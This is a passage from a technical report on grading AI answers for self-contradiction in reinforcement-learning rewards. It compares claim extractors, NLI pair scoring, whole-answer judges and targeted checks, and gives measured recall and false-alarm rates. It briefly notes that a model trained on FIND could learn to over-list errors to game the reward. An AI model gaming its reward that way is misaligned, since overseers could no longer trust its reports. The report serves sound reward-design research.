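Suppose an extractor keeps recommendations but writes only bare claims. From answer X, which recommends A in its first paragraph and B in its fourth, it produces:

- Choose supplier A.
- Choose supplier B.

The extractor produces the same two lines from answer Y, which recommends A if price decides and B if delivery time decides. The four supporting facts are also identical. Any program that then compares the claims receives the same input for both answers, so it must flag both or neither. A better comparison model can't help, because extraction has already removed the difference between the answers.

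Now suppose the extractor fills in a record for each claim.

| Field | X, paragraph 1 | X, paragraph 4 | Y, first option | Y, second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Supplier for this order | Supplier for this order | Supplier for this order | Supplier for this order |
| Position | Choose A | Choose B | Choose A | Choose B |
| Condition | None | None | Price decides | Delivery time decides |
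| Speaker | The answer itself | The answer itself | The answer itself | The answer itself |
| Certainty | Stated flatly | Stated flatly | Stated flatly | Stated flatly |
| Time | This order | This order | This order | This order |
| Withdrawn later | No | No | No | No |

X's two records differ only in their position, and the user asked for one supplier, so they cannot both be right. Y's records differ in both position and condition. The grader still has to judge whether two conditions can apply to the same choice, but the records now contain the information it needs.

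The condition field is enough to separate X from Y. The other fields matter because other consistent answers can shrink to the same bare list:

- **Speaker:** "Your warehouse manager says to choose A, but B is the better choice."
- **Certainty:** "A is probably the right choice, but there is a one-in-three chance that it's B."
- **Time:** "Buy from A until its price rises in March, and from B after that."
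- **Withdrawal:** "Choose A. Actually, A cannot deliver by Friday, so choose B."

With Y, there are five consistent answers that a careless extractor could turn into "choose A" and "choose B". The certainty field should hold the answer's own words, as the prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* requires for hedges. A scale such as "high, medium, low" would blur the difference between "almost certainly" and "probably".

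The withdrawal field is the hardest to fill, because the correction comes after the claim. Claimify splits each sentence into claims using the five sentences before it as context and none after. VeriScore includes one sentence after, and TriQua processes long texts in chunks, each with only the preceding chunk as context. None of them could detect that paragraph four withdraws a recommendation made in paragraph one. A condition can also be lost if it appears too far above the claim. If a heading reads "If price matters most" and eight bullet points follow, the last ones may reach the extractor without it. Metropolitansky and Larson describe this problem with long lists, and Claimify can take the headings as extra input. For answers of ordinary length, it is simpler to give the extractor the prompt and the entire answer.

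### An extractor inside a training reward

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a claim extractor inside a GRPO reward to improve factual accuracy. The "consistency" in their title, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, is between what the policy writes and the knowledge already in the original model. They used a 72-billion-parameter model to produce 10,187 examples with the Claimify method, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them to extract claims with less compute. During the policy's training, a second model scores each claim for truthfulness, and the reward includes the average score. Another part of the reward compares the answer with a prepared checklist of verified facts.

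In the main run on a 14-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the share of facts supported by Wikipedia, as measured by FActScore, from 46.8% to 61.2%, so an extractor can be good enough to train on. The experiment doesn't show whether this extractor would suit a consistency check, and there are reasons to doubt it. Its prompt specifies claims that are objectively verifiable, indivisible and explicit in meaning. The prompt excludes subjective judgements and doesn't mention conditions, hedges or attribution. Li, Wang and colleagues report accuracy for the model that compares answers with the checklist (90% on 81 English questions) and for the 14-billion-parameter truthfulness model (83%), but not for the extractor.

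Extraction errors matter less when the reward averages truthfulness over claims than when it depends on consistency. If an answer has 30 claims and the extractor distorts one, the average truthfulness score moves by at most a thirtieth. In a consistency check, the distorted claim can conflict with a sound one, and under a strict rule that single conflict could make the answer lose its entire reward.

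One of their prompts also shows how an extraction pipeline can hide a conflict. The checklist comes from claims in eight sampled answers, and where these conflict, the model must write "Some evidence suggests" one thing "while others indicate" another. That is sensible for combining several answers, but a grader that did the same with the claims of a single answer would turn a contradiction into a balanced report of two views.

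### Extracting first or reading the whole answer

The alternative is to skip the list of claims and have a judge read the prompt and the answer together and report any contradiction. The judge then reads each condition in its original context, and there are no extraction errors to pass on.

Even a low error rate per claim can affect many answers. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, Claimify extracted about 31 claims per answer, and 1% of its claims were unfaithful. If those errors were independent, about 27% of answers would contain at least one. Most unfaithful claims would not conflict with anything. But the published evidence suggests that strong models contradict themselves in roughly 1% of answers or fewer, so if extraction errors created a false conflict in even one in twenty of the affected answers, false conflicts would outnumber real ones. Newer models probably extract claims more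 accurately than GPT-4o did, but in a grader they would also have to handle the conditional advice that Claimify avoids.

Fact-checking evidence also favours reading the text directly, at least when it is short. Liu and colleagues gave models a claim and the evidence needed to judge it. With Qwen3.5-397B, judging the claim directly scored slightly higher on F1, which combines precision and recall, than splitting it with TriQua first (86.2 against 85.9). The gap was larger with a smaller model from the same family (87.6 against 83.5). Splitting made the verdicts too strict, because one rejected part was enough to reject the claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part came with its own matching evidence, raising balanced accuracy by about 5 points on one dataset. When every part came with the same general evidence,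 the gain on that dataset disappeared, and accuracy on another fell by about 5 points. In a consistency check, the other claims serve as the evidence, so splitting is likely to help only if the grader compares claims about the same subject under the same conditions.

These experiments used short claims, and a long answer is harder to judge in one reading. If the judge misses a conflict between a figure in the second paragraph and one in the ninth, a developer has no list of claims to check for the cause. Reading the whole answer does not prevent false alarms either. The PatternEval judge read whole answers, and nearly half of its contradiction flags were wrong. Extraction gives the grader specific pairs of claims to compare, however far apart they are, and the pointers it needs to withhold credit from particular rubric items.

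To combine the two approaches, the grader can extract records and use them to find suspicious pairs, and a judge can then read both source passages within the full answer before any reward changes. A dropped "if" then leads to an extra reading instead of a lower reward. The second reading cannot recover a claim that the extractor never listed, so the extractor should list too many claims rather than too few. This advice is based on the kinds of error each method makes. The experiments above did not test the combination on contradictions within one answer.

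### Auditing an extractor on a small sample

A useful audit takes a few days at most. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers. They found one claim that was unfaithful to its answer and 13 that did not make sense alone, and they also found that 3 claims were missing. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), experts compared four extractors by rating their output on 25 answers without knowing which extractor had produced it.

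An extractor could pass an audit like the first and still be unsafe for this purpose. The answers in that audit were biographies and texts on science and geography, which probably contain mostly unqualified statements and few conditions, so an extractor could lose many of the conditions and still score above 99%. A developer should therefore sample mostly nuanced answers and count qualifiers instead of claims. One person marks every condition, attribution, hedge, date and withdrawal in the answers before seeing the extractor's output. A second person then counts how many appear in the right record. If 4 of 200 are missing, the loss rate is 2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 5%. Both people should also note any recommendation the extractor left out and any "if" clause it turned into a fact.

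A language model can extend the audit to more answers, but its verdicts need checking first. Metropolitansky and Larson compared automatic faithfulness verdicts with their own labels on 80 claims. A prompted GPT-4o disagreed with their labels on 5 claims, and an older, specialised NLI model disagreed on 32 or 12, depending on how much context it received. Judging qualifiers seems to be harder. Liu and colleagues had two large models look for misused qualifiers, and the models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.4.

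The developer can also test the extractor with paired answers, which takes little effort. The developer takes answers like Y, deletes the conditions to produce answers like X, and runs the extractor on both versions. If both versions produce the same records, the extractor has lost the conditions. The developer can do the same with attributions, hedges, dates and withdrawals, and can repeat the test on new answers as training changes how the policy writes.

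## Detecting contradictions among the claims

The extractor records each claim in an answer, the conditions attached to it, and who is making it. The grader then has to find claims that cannot all be true. It can compare the claims two at a time, have a judge read the whole answer, or examine only the claims that earned credit on the rubric. Most tests of these methods used contracts, news stories or financial reports, so the results only roughly indicate how the methods would perform on a policy's answers.

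### Comparing claims two at a time

The oldest method uses an NLI model, typically a small network that gives a probability for each of the three labels.

1. It writes each record as a full sentence that includes the condition, speaker and date. "Choose A" becomes "If price decides, the one supplier for this order should be A."
2. It gives the model claim $i$ followed by claim $j$ and notes the contradiction probability $p_{ij}$. Then it swaps the two claims and notes $p_{ji}$.
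3. It keeps the higher value as the score of the pair, $s_{ij} = \max(p_{ij}, p_{ji})$.
4. It flags every pair whose score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7.

Without the words "the one supplier", a model that isn't shown the question could reasonably label "choose A" and "choose B" neutral. Swapping the order of the claims matters because NLI models take the first text as given and test the second against it. The two scores can therefore differ, even though two claims that contradict each other do so in either order.

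An answer with $n$ claims has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 190 for 20 claims and 780 for 40. Scoring both directions doubles the number of model runs. A worse problem is that every pair is another chance for a false flag. Suppose the model wrongly flags one consistent pair in a thousand, and its errors are independent. A consistent answer with 20 claims then has a 17% chance of at least one false flag, and one with 40 claims has a 54% chance. A threshold that works for short answers can therefore be far too low for long ones.

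The grader can reduce the number of pairs by comparing only claims about the same subject. Forty claims spread evenly over five subjects make 140 pairs instead of 780. But if the extractor files one claim under "delivery" and another under "lead time", the grader never compares them.

In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) tested NLI on text fairly similar to a model's answers. They had a language model write 50 business and legal documents of four to six paragraphs and insert contradictions into them. On 100 pairs of passages from within single documents, the NLI model found 81.6% of the contradictions, but only about 37% of the pairs it flagged were contradictory. On the same pairs, GPT-4o found 76.3% with a precision of 74.4%. These percentages imply that the NLI model found 31 of 38 contradictory pairs and GPT-4o found 29, a difference too small to be meaningful. They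 also imply 52 false flags from the NLI model and 10 from GPT-4o, so the difference in precision is real.

NLI did worse in newer tests on contracts. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed legal statements with the clauses of 52 nondisclosure agreements. The NLI model found 52% of the contradictions, and 24% of its flags were correct. A larger version did no better. Three general language models found 81% to 97% of the contradictions, and 84% to 99% of their flags were correct. In a separate test on personnel policies, the NLI model almost always missed conflicts over deadlines or over who has authority to approve something. Such conflicts often involve no opposing words, as is also the case when an answer says both "choose A" and "choose B".

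### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Even a perfect pairwise model would miss some contradictions. Suppose an answer about a marketing plan contains these claims:

- The total budget is 100.
- Spend 60 on advertising.
- Spend 60 on events.

Spending 60 on advertising fits a budget of 100, and so does spending 60 on events. The two spending claims are also compatible with each other, because a total of 120 conflicts only with the budget. All three pairs should therefore get low contradiction scores, even though the three claims can't all be true.

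Checking every group of three would catch the contradiction in this plan, but not in a plan with six items of 20 each, since any five of them fit the budget. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that for any group size $k$, there is a set of constraints in which any $k$ can hold together but the whole set cannot. Checking larger groups also quickly becomes impractical, because 40 claims already make 9,880 groups of three.

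A model that reads all the claims at once can do better. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, a 2025 preprint, reports a test of this approach.

In the experiment, models received a list of relative positions of objects on an invented map. The positions could not all be true, and the models had to either infer where one object lay relative to another or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o identified the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases, while o4-mini, which reasons before answering, identified it in 99%. The lists contained only the conflicting relations, so finding one impossible budget in a long answer would be harder.

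Noticing a conflict is also easier than identifying the claims responsible for it. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gave models lists of about 30 claims, most with planted conflicts, and asked for the largest subset that could all be true. Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept on lists built from small edits to Wikipedia, compared with 98% on lists from another fact-checking dataset. A grader that performed as it did on the Wikipedia lists would withhold credit from many sound claims.

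Their remedy is a search in which the judge only checks whether a given set of claims is consistent. If the full list is inconsistent, the program splits it in half and tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues within it. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each, so the program holds one half fixed while it shrinks the other, and then does the reverse. It stops when removing any one of the remaining claims would make the rest consistent. For the marketing plan, the remaining claims are the budget and the two spending claims.

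With this search, Opus 4.6 kept 97% of the valid claims on the Wikipedia lists. The number of questions grows with the size of the conflict times the logarithm of the number of claims, whereas comparing all pairs of 30 claims takes 435 questions. But the planted conflicts were all between pairs of claims, so the results don't show how well the search handles conflicts among more than two claims, such as those in a budget. Nearly all the lists contained conflicts, so the results are also weak evidence of how often the judge would find fault with a consistent answer.

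### Having a judge read the whole answer

Having a judge read the full text is a short procedure that needs no list of claims. The judge can detect a conflict among any number of them.

1. The judge receives the user's prompt, the whole answer and a definition of contradiction. The instructions state that claims with different conditions, speakers or dates can be compatible, and that a withdrawn claim no longer counts.
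2. For each contradiction, the judge quotes every conflicting passage and explains why they cannot all be true. If it can't quote the passages, it has to report no contradiction.
3. A program confirms that each quotation appears in the answer and discards any report that fails.

Detecting contradictions in advice requires a more practical test than truth. Sami and colleagues call two rules contradictory if both can apply to the same situation but no course of action satisfies both. Answer X fails this test, but answer Y passes because a user can follow its conditional advice.

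The standard test for this method is ContraDoc (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), which is built from news articles, stories and Wikipedia text. It has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 consistent ones. The documents range from 100 to 2,200 tokens, about the length of a chatbot's answers. GPT-4 wrote the contradictions and people verified them. The contradictions are of eight types: negation, numbers, content, opinion, emotion, relationships, facts that require outside knowledge, and effects that don't match their causes. In 73 documents the conflict lies within one sentence, in 220 the two sides are at most four sentences apart, and in 155 they are further apart.

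The original results are now dated. GPT-4 flagged 8% of self-contradictory documents when asked only whether a document contradicted itself, and 39% when asked to quote evidence for a yes. When told that a contradiction existed and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, it included the planted one in 70% of documents. This rate was 88% for contradictions about numbers and 50% for those about emotions.

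GPT-4 found 89% of the widely separated contradictions but only 51% of those within a sentence, the opposite of what one would expect. Li, Raheja and Kumar suggest that the types of contradiction differed between the groups. The result therefore suggests that, in texts of this length, the kind of conflict matters more than distance. It doesn't show that distance makes contradictions easier to find.

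A model can correctly report that a document contains a contradiction but cite the wrong sentence as evidence. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on the same documents. It flagged 76.3% of the contradictory ones but quoted the planted sentence in only 53.6%. A grader would have withheld credit from the wrong claim in the rest of the flagged documents.

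The researchers also tried deleting the quoted sentences and asking again until the model found nothing more. This raised the share of documents where the model quoted the right sentence from 53.6% to 63.4%, but it also raised the number of sentences quoted per flagged document from 2.1 to 6.4. A final call that reviewed the quoted sentences cut that number to 2.3 and the share to 57.1%. Documents with two contradictions were much harder. When the researchers pooled the quotations from several GPT-4o answers, the pool included both planted sentences for only about 5% of these documents. A judge may therefore find one conflict and miss another that affects more of the reward.

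### Training a small model to detect contradictions

A developer might hope to replace a large judge with a small, specialised one. In *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect contradictions in documents. They generated documents with and without contradictions and first trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning about them. They then used GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts, correct evidence and proper formatting. The reward also included the share of the document's sentences that the model mentioned in its reasoning, because earlier versions often reached a verdict after considering only a few.

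The model mentioned 85% of the sentences, up from about a quarter. Its accuracy on ContraDoc rose from 38.5% to 51.1%. A "yes" counted as correct only if the model also quoted the right sentence. Agreement between repeated runs rose from 59.6% to 76.2%.

These gains look smaller next to other baselines. The 38.5% baseline is the original model prompted to reason step by step. Without that prompt it scored 48.1%, mostly by answering "no". A detector that always answered "no" would score 49.6%, since about half the documents are consistent. The trained model is still far more useful than such a detector, because it finds many contradictions. But its precision and recall on the plain yes-or-no question imply that it also flagged about 43% of the consistent documents. A training grader that used it would penalise a large share of sound answers.

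### What the results on long professional documents show

Tests of newer models mostly use much longer texts. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a set of 500 documents, each with one error inserted by financial experts. The test set contains 375 of them. The documents include economic reports, company filings, bond disclosures and non-fiction books, and their median length is 35,000 tokens. The model being tested lists every inconsistency it finds, with quotations and an explanation. A judge model then decides whether the list includes the inserted error.

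*Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (Kensho, 2026) reports that GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. A later table gives 76% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 found 92% of the errors in the labour statistics reports, which average about 10,000 tokens, but 60% in the bond disclosures, which average 123,000.

The models also listed problems that nobody had inserted. In 50 research papers from arXiv, GPT-5 made 196 suggestions, and two of the researchers judged 136 (69%) to be legitimate inconsistencies. On the documents in FIND, experts accepted about 53% of the suggestions. The human judges often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.38 for the papers and 0.31 for the financial documents). Even experts can't always tell whether a passage is inconsistent, so a training grader needs a narrower definition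 of a contradiction than "something here doesn't add up".

Naturally occurring errors were harder to find than inserted ones. GPT-5 found 12 of 25 inconsistencies that the papers' authors had later corrected. In financial reports with known errors, mostly in long tables, the best models found only 7% to 11% of them. Recall on inserted errors can therefore be a poor predictor of recall on the contradictions a policy produces by itself.

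Judging by length alone, a grader should find contradictions more easily in a short answer than in the long documents of the original study. For the study's two best models, recall fell by 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens, so extrapolating from 35,000 tokens to a 1,000-token answer would add about nine points. But that is a correlation across long documents, and the kinds of error also differ. More than half the inserted errors are numerical, such as a total that doesn't match its rows, and another 29% are structural, such as a reference to the wrong table. A short answer rarely contains either kind, and its most serious contradictions are between recommendations or explanations.

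The surrounding text also differs, since a bond disclosure mostly states facts without qualification, while business advice is full of conditions and alternatives that resemble contradictions. A judge could therefore find more of the real conflicts in short answers but with worse precision. Lovering and colleagues also warn against using FIND for training, because a model rewarded only for including the inserted error could learn to list too many errors.

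There is less evidence on model-written text. Apart from PatternEval, whose judge is unreliable, the closest match is *LegalWiz*. Its documents are a suitable length, but their contradictions were deliberate and the judge was GPT-4o. A developer can make a better-matched test from the paired answers used to audit the extractor, since each pair has a consistent version and a contradictory one whose conflicting passages are known.

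### Checking only the claims that earn credit

A grader can stop an answer from earning points for incompatible positions by examining only the claims that earned points, so it doesn't need to find every contradiction. The targeted check does so after the rubric judge has finished.

1. For each item it marks as met, the rubric judge quotes the passage that earned the credit.
2. A second call receives the prompt, the answer and that passage. It asks whether the answer elsewhere denies the claim, or makes it impossible, under the same conditions and in its own voice.
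3. If so, the judge quotes the conflicting passage, and a program confirms that both quotations appear in the answer.
4. The grader records the item as contested.

In answer X, the fourth paragraph earns the 4 points for recommending B. The second call finds that the first paragraph recommends A, so the item for recommending B is contested, but the four items for supporting facts are not. In answer Y, the passage that earned credit recommends B if delivery time is the deciding factor, and nothing in the answer contradicts that.

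The question has to be about the claim that earned the credit, because the rubric item may be worded too generally to reveal a contradiction. Suppose an item requires the answer to "state the delivery time", and the answer gives three days in one place and three weeks in another. Both statements fit the item, even though they contradict each other. The question includes the words "makes it impossible" to cover conflicts like the one in the marketing budget, where no single sentence contradicts "spend 60 on advertising", but the budget and the spending on events together rule it out.

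This takes one question per credited item, or five for answer X, and it links each conflict to the points it affects. It misses contradictions among claims that earn no credit, such as two dates for a supplier's founding, so an answer could pass the check and still confuse its reader. The method also depends on the rubric judge quoting the right passage. If an answer states the same claim twice, once with a condition and once without, quoting the wrong version can hide a conflict or produce a false one.

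The available evidence comes from similar tasks. Li, Raheja and Kumar gave GPT-4 one side of a planted contradiction and asked it to find the other, which it did in 77.2% of cases. Without help, it flagged only 39% of contradictory documents, but the comparison is unfair because in the first task GPT-4 had been told that a contradiction existed. It had also been told this when it picked five suspicious sentences and succeeded in 70% of documents. Compared with that result, pointing to a sentence seems to help only a little, although the two tasks aren't identical. Neither result shows how often GPT-4 would wrongly report a contradiction when given a claim that nothing contradicts.

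The contract test by Sami and colleagues is more encouraging. Its fixed statements have the same role as the credited claims. One statement is that a party may keep some confidential information after returning the rest, which contradicts a clause in one agreement that requires the return of all copies. Human annotators had found the contradictions in real agreements, so none were planted. GPT-5.1 found 81% of them with 99% precision, and Llama-4-Maverick found 91% with 93% precision. The researchers chose agreements with unusually many contradictions, so precision would be lower where contradictions are rare. The statements also came from outside the agreements, whereas a credited claim is part of the answer and may depend on conditions several paragraphs away.

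### Using a filter before the judge

An NLI model takes less compute than a judge but is less precise, so a grader can use the NLI model to select suspicious pairs and the judge to decide on them. Nakashima, Tamiya and Kakizaki at NEC tested this in 2026 on a database of 500 records, half of which they had altered to contradict the others. Their baseline compared each record with its five most similar neighbours and had GPT-4o-mini judge every pair. Adding an NLI filter with a threshold of 0.7 raised precision from 0.35 to 0.43, lowered recall from 0.95 to 0.90, and reduced the tokens the judge processed by about a third. More than half the flags were still wrong, so filtering doesn't make up for a weak judge.

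A filter limits what the whole system can find. If it forwards 90% of the contradictions to the judge and the judge confirms 90% of those, overall recall is 81%. Mantravadi and colleagues reduce this loss by also sending the judge any pair that the NLI model classifies with low confidence. When the two models disagree, the scoring formula uses the verdict with the higher confidence. Precision and recall both reached 89.5%, compared with 74.4% and 76.3% for GPT-4o alone. The higher recall represents only five more of the 38 contradictory pairs, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

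The judge also needs the text around the two claims. Sami and colleagues first had a small language model select possible contradictions in two sets of personnel policies and told it to keep any doubtful ones. GPT-5.1 then judged each pair, either alone or with up to five clauses on each side of both passages.

| Policies | What GPT-5.1 read | Planted contradictions found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
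| Local government | The two clauses alone | 81 of 100 | 29 |
| Local government | The clauses in context | 76 of 100 | 5 |
| University | The two clauses alone | 43 of 50 | 29 |
| University | The clauses in context | 43 of 50 | 6 |

Showing the judge the surrounding text removed about four-fifths of the false flags, usually because a neighbouring clause stated an exception, and lost few real contradictions. This supports having the judge check the original wording before the grader lowers any reward. But the judge's results got worse when it could search the documents for further material. The researchers suggest that unrelated passages helped it explain away real conflicts.

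They also compared this two-step method with asking a model to find every contradiction in a document in one reading. With Mistral-Large and Llama-4-Maverick, the single reading found over 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of its flags were correct. Stronger models may do better, as GPT-5's results on FIND suggest. Still, the false flags are a good reason to treat a judge's first report on a long text as a list of candidates and have a second call examine each one.

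A filter that scores pairs of claims will discard the marketing budget before it reaches the judge, so a grader that uses one should also include a separate question about the whole answer, or a program that adds up the amounts in the records.

### Matching the method to the answer and the rubric

None of these experiments compares all the methods on the same answers, so the choices below are inferences from the kinds of error each method makes. The lengths are rough guides.

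| Answer | Rubric | Suggested method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few paragraphs | Specific items, such as "recommends supplier B" | Targeted check of each credited claim | Misses conflicts that earn no credit |
| A few paragraphs | Broad items, such as "explains the trade-offs", or one overall rating | Judge reads the whole answer and quotes the conflicting passages | May stop after the first conflict |
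| One to three pages, with 20 to 40 claims | Specific items | Targeted check, plus one reading of the whole answer | Depends on the rubric judge quoting the right passages |
| One to three pages, with 20 to 40 claims | Broad items or one overall rating | Judge reads the whole answer, then a second call examines each reported conflict | The second call can't recover what the first one missed |
| A long report with hundreds of claims | Any | Filter selects pairs on the same subject, then a judge reads each pair in context | Misses conflicts among three or more claims |

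Pairwise NLI isn't listed as a complete method in the table because its precision is too low for its verdicts to change the reward. It is best used as a filter for long reports, where running a large judge on every pair is impractical. For short answers, the filter saves little and can discard contradictions that the judge might have caught.

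## False alarms on nuanced answers

Strong models seem to contradict themselves in about 1% of answers or fewer, so nearly all the answers a consistency check grades are consistent. This makes its false alarm rate, the share of consistent answers it flags, at least as important as the share of contradictions it finds. Nuanced answers are the most likely to be wrongly flagged because they state conditions, report several views, give probabilities or correct earlier statements. If the grader penalizes these answers, it trains the policy to stop writing them.

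### Consistent text that looks contradictory

| Form | Example | What the judge has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | "Take the train if you have luggage and the bus if you don't." | Each recommendation covers a different case |
| Reported views | "The landlord says the boiler is new, but the inspector thinks it is 15 years old." | The answer asserts neither age itself |
| Objection and reply | "You might think a fixed-rate loan always costs more. It doesn't if rates rise." | The answer rejects the first claim |
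| Probabilities over rival answers | "The rash is probably eczema (70%), but it could be ringworm (30%)." | Neither diagnosis is a flat assertion |
| Self-correction | "The deadline is 1 May. Correction: it is now 15 May." | The second date replaces the first |
| Different times or scopes | "Sales fell in March but rose over the year." | The two periods differ |
| Rounding | "The trip costs about $2,000", and later "The total is $1,960." | The first figure is approximate |
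| A shared name | "Georgia borders Florida", and later "Georgia borders Turkey." | One Georgia is a US state and the other a country |

The claim records described earlier have fields for most of these distinctions, but not for the last one, so a record whose subject is "Georgia" could mean either place.

Some published definitions deliberately count compatible statements as conflicts. *Scope of Pre-trained Language Models for Detecting Conflicting Health Information* (2022) treats "Don't consume alcohol" and "Don't drink alcohol if you're pregnant" as a conditional conflict. That makes sense for a tool that warns patients about confusing advice, but someone who never drinks follows both instructions. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts conflicts in a model's input into six types. Four of them (temporal, granularity, perspective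 and ambiguity) can include statements that are all true when each is read with the right date, level of detail, viewpoint or meaning. A developer who borrows a detector or its training data should check which definition it uses, because a detector can be accurate by its own labels and still flag answers that don't contradict themselves.

A developer may dislike self-correction for reasons other than contradiction. The judge prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote for PatternEval, for example, counts visible wavering and self-correction as leaked reasoning. Scoring leaked reasoning and contradiction separately lets a grader discourage rambling without treating a corrected date as a false claim.

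### What triggers the mistakes

Older detectors often flag a contradiction because of a single word. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) traced 13% of a sample of an NLI model's errors to strong negation words such as "no" and "not", which led the model to label compatible sentences as contradictory. *A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models* (2022) lists false alarms from a detector for German text, including one on a reworded conditional.

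Concessions also cause false alarms. In an example from *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), Jesse helps Skylar even though Jesse has homework to do. An NLI model gave this a high contradiction score, as if helping Skylar meant there was no homework. An objection followed by a reply has a similar structure. In the same analysis, both the NLI model and a language model often treated accusations as facts. A detector that made this mistake would read the landlord's claim about the boiler as the answer's own and find that it conflicts with the inspector's estimate.

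NLI models also struggle to tell when two sentences are about different things. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) paired claims with sentences from unrelated Wikipedia pages. The correct label for these pairs is nearly always neutral, but the model predicted contradiction much more often than entailment. This is another reason to compare only claims about the same subject.

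Systems built on language models make subtler errors. Semnani and colleagues analysed the false flags of CLAIRE, their tool for finding Wikipedia facts that conflict with other articles. It wrongly flagged harmless rounding, facts about different dates, translated titles, legitimate disagreements among scholars, and differences of belief, such as Alice thinking the Earth is flat while Bob thinks it is round. All the systems they tested often confused different things that share a name. CLAIRE compares a fact with passages by other writers, so its inputs probably contain more shared names and outdated figures than a single answer would. A check on one answer should still make the date errors, though, because they arose when a fact was extracted without its date.

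Other error analyses compare a text with its source, so only some of their findings apply to a single answer. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had four models look for errors in news summaries, then read 100 false alarms from each model. The two most common causes were missed deductions, where the model didn't recognize that the article implied the statement, and omissions, where the model treated a detail missing from the summary as an error. Omissions have no close counterpart in a consistency check, since one paragraph doesn't have to repeat what another contains. Missed deductions can happen there too. For example, an answer that gives a price as $100 a month and later as $1,200 a year is consistent, but a judge has to multiply to see that. The models also read wording too literally and sometimes flagged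 things that neither text contained.

The wording of the question also affects false alarms. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues correctly told the models that a summary contained errors, precision fell for three of the four, and GPT-4o's dropped from 77% to 70%. When asked to list every error instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, the models caught more of the flawed summaries but also raised more false alarms. A grader's prompt should therefore not suggest that the answer contains errors.

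### Measured false alarm rates

The clearest figures come from Tan and colleagues, who ran two models on all of ContraDoc, including its 442 consistent documents, using three prompting methods. In direct prompting, they asked once for a verdict and quotations. In majority voting, they asked several times and took the most common verdict. In self-criticism, the model saw the document and its first answer again, kept the answer if it was very confident, and otherwise revised it.

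| Model and method | Consistent documents flagged | Contradictory documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 39.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o, majority voting | 29.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, direct prompting | 25.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, majority voting | 33.9% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, self-criticism | 11.9% | 26.7% |

Self-criticism helped GPT-4o a great deal and reduced its recall only modestly. With Llama, it removed about half the false alarms but also more than half the correct detections, so the detector mostly answered "no".

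GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a developer today would use a newer judge, which should do better on the same documents. But any model may do worse on a policy's answers to business or medical prompts, which contain more conditional advice than ContraDoc does.

Wang and colleagues tested more recent judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, on 2,500 responses that people had labelled. Their prompt exempts hedged statements, claims that differ in condition, time or viewpoint, and alternatives that the response later withdraws, and it requires the judge to locate two incompatible passages. The judges' F1 for contradictions was still only 56% to 62.5%. The best judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, found about 75% of the contradictions, with 54% precision. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 7% of consistent responses if a tenth of all responses were contradictory, or 16% if a fifth were. The researchers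 deliberately included many faulty responses and many on which judges disagreed, so the false alarm rate on ordinary answers should be lower.

On their main benchmark, the same judge flagged fewer than 0.5% of the responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 when those models reasoned first, so its false alarm rate on those responses was below 0.5% even if every flag was wrong. A recent judge with a careful prompt can therefore raise very few false alarms on answers from strong models. But these answers were to questions about images, such as reading a chart or identifying an object, and probably few of them weighed alternatives.

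Results are much worse on text full of exceptions, even with a model from 2026. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicting rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. They gave Claude Opus 5 groups of related rules, with their context, and had it report any inconsistencies. Two reviewers accepted 3 of its 221 reports. When the model read the whole document in one prompt, it made 16 reports, none of them valid. In most of the false reports from the grouped rules, the model ignored something in the document that resolved the conflict, such as an explicit exception, a worked example, or a response that would satisfy both rules.

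That is a precision of 1.4%. It can't be converted into a false alarm rate per answer, because all the reports concern one document that many people had already edited. It is still the best available evidence on conditional text, and it suggests that a strong model asked just to find conflicts will report them whether or not they exist. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to give a false alarm rate for a current model on hedged or conditional answers, so developers have to measure it themselves.

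### Rare contradictions and many comparisons

A false alarm rate that sounds tolerable can mean that nearly every flag is wrong. Let $\rho$ be the share of answers that are contradictory, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false alarm rate. The precision is then

$$\frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho)F}.$$

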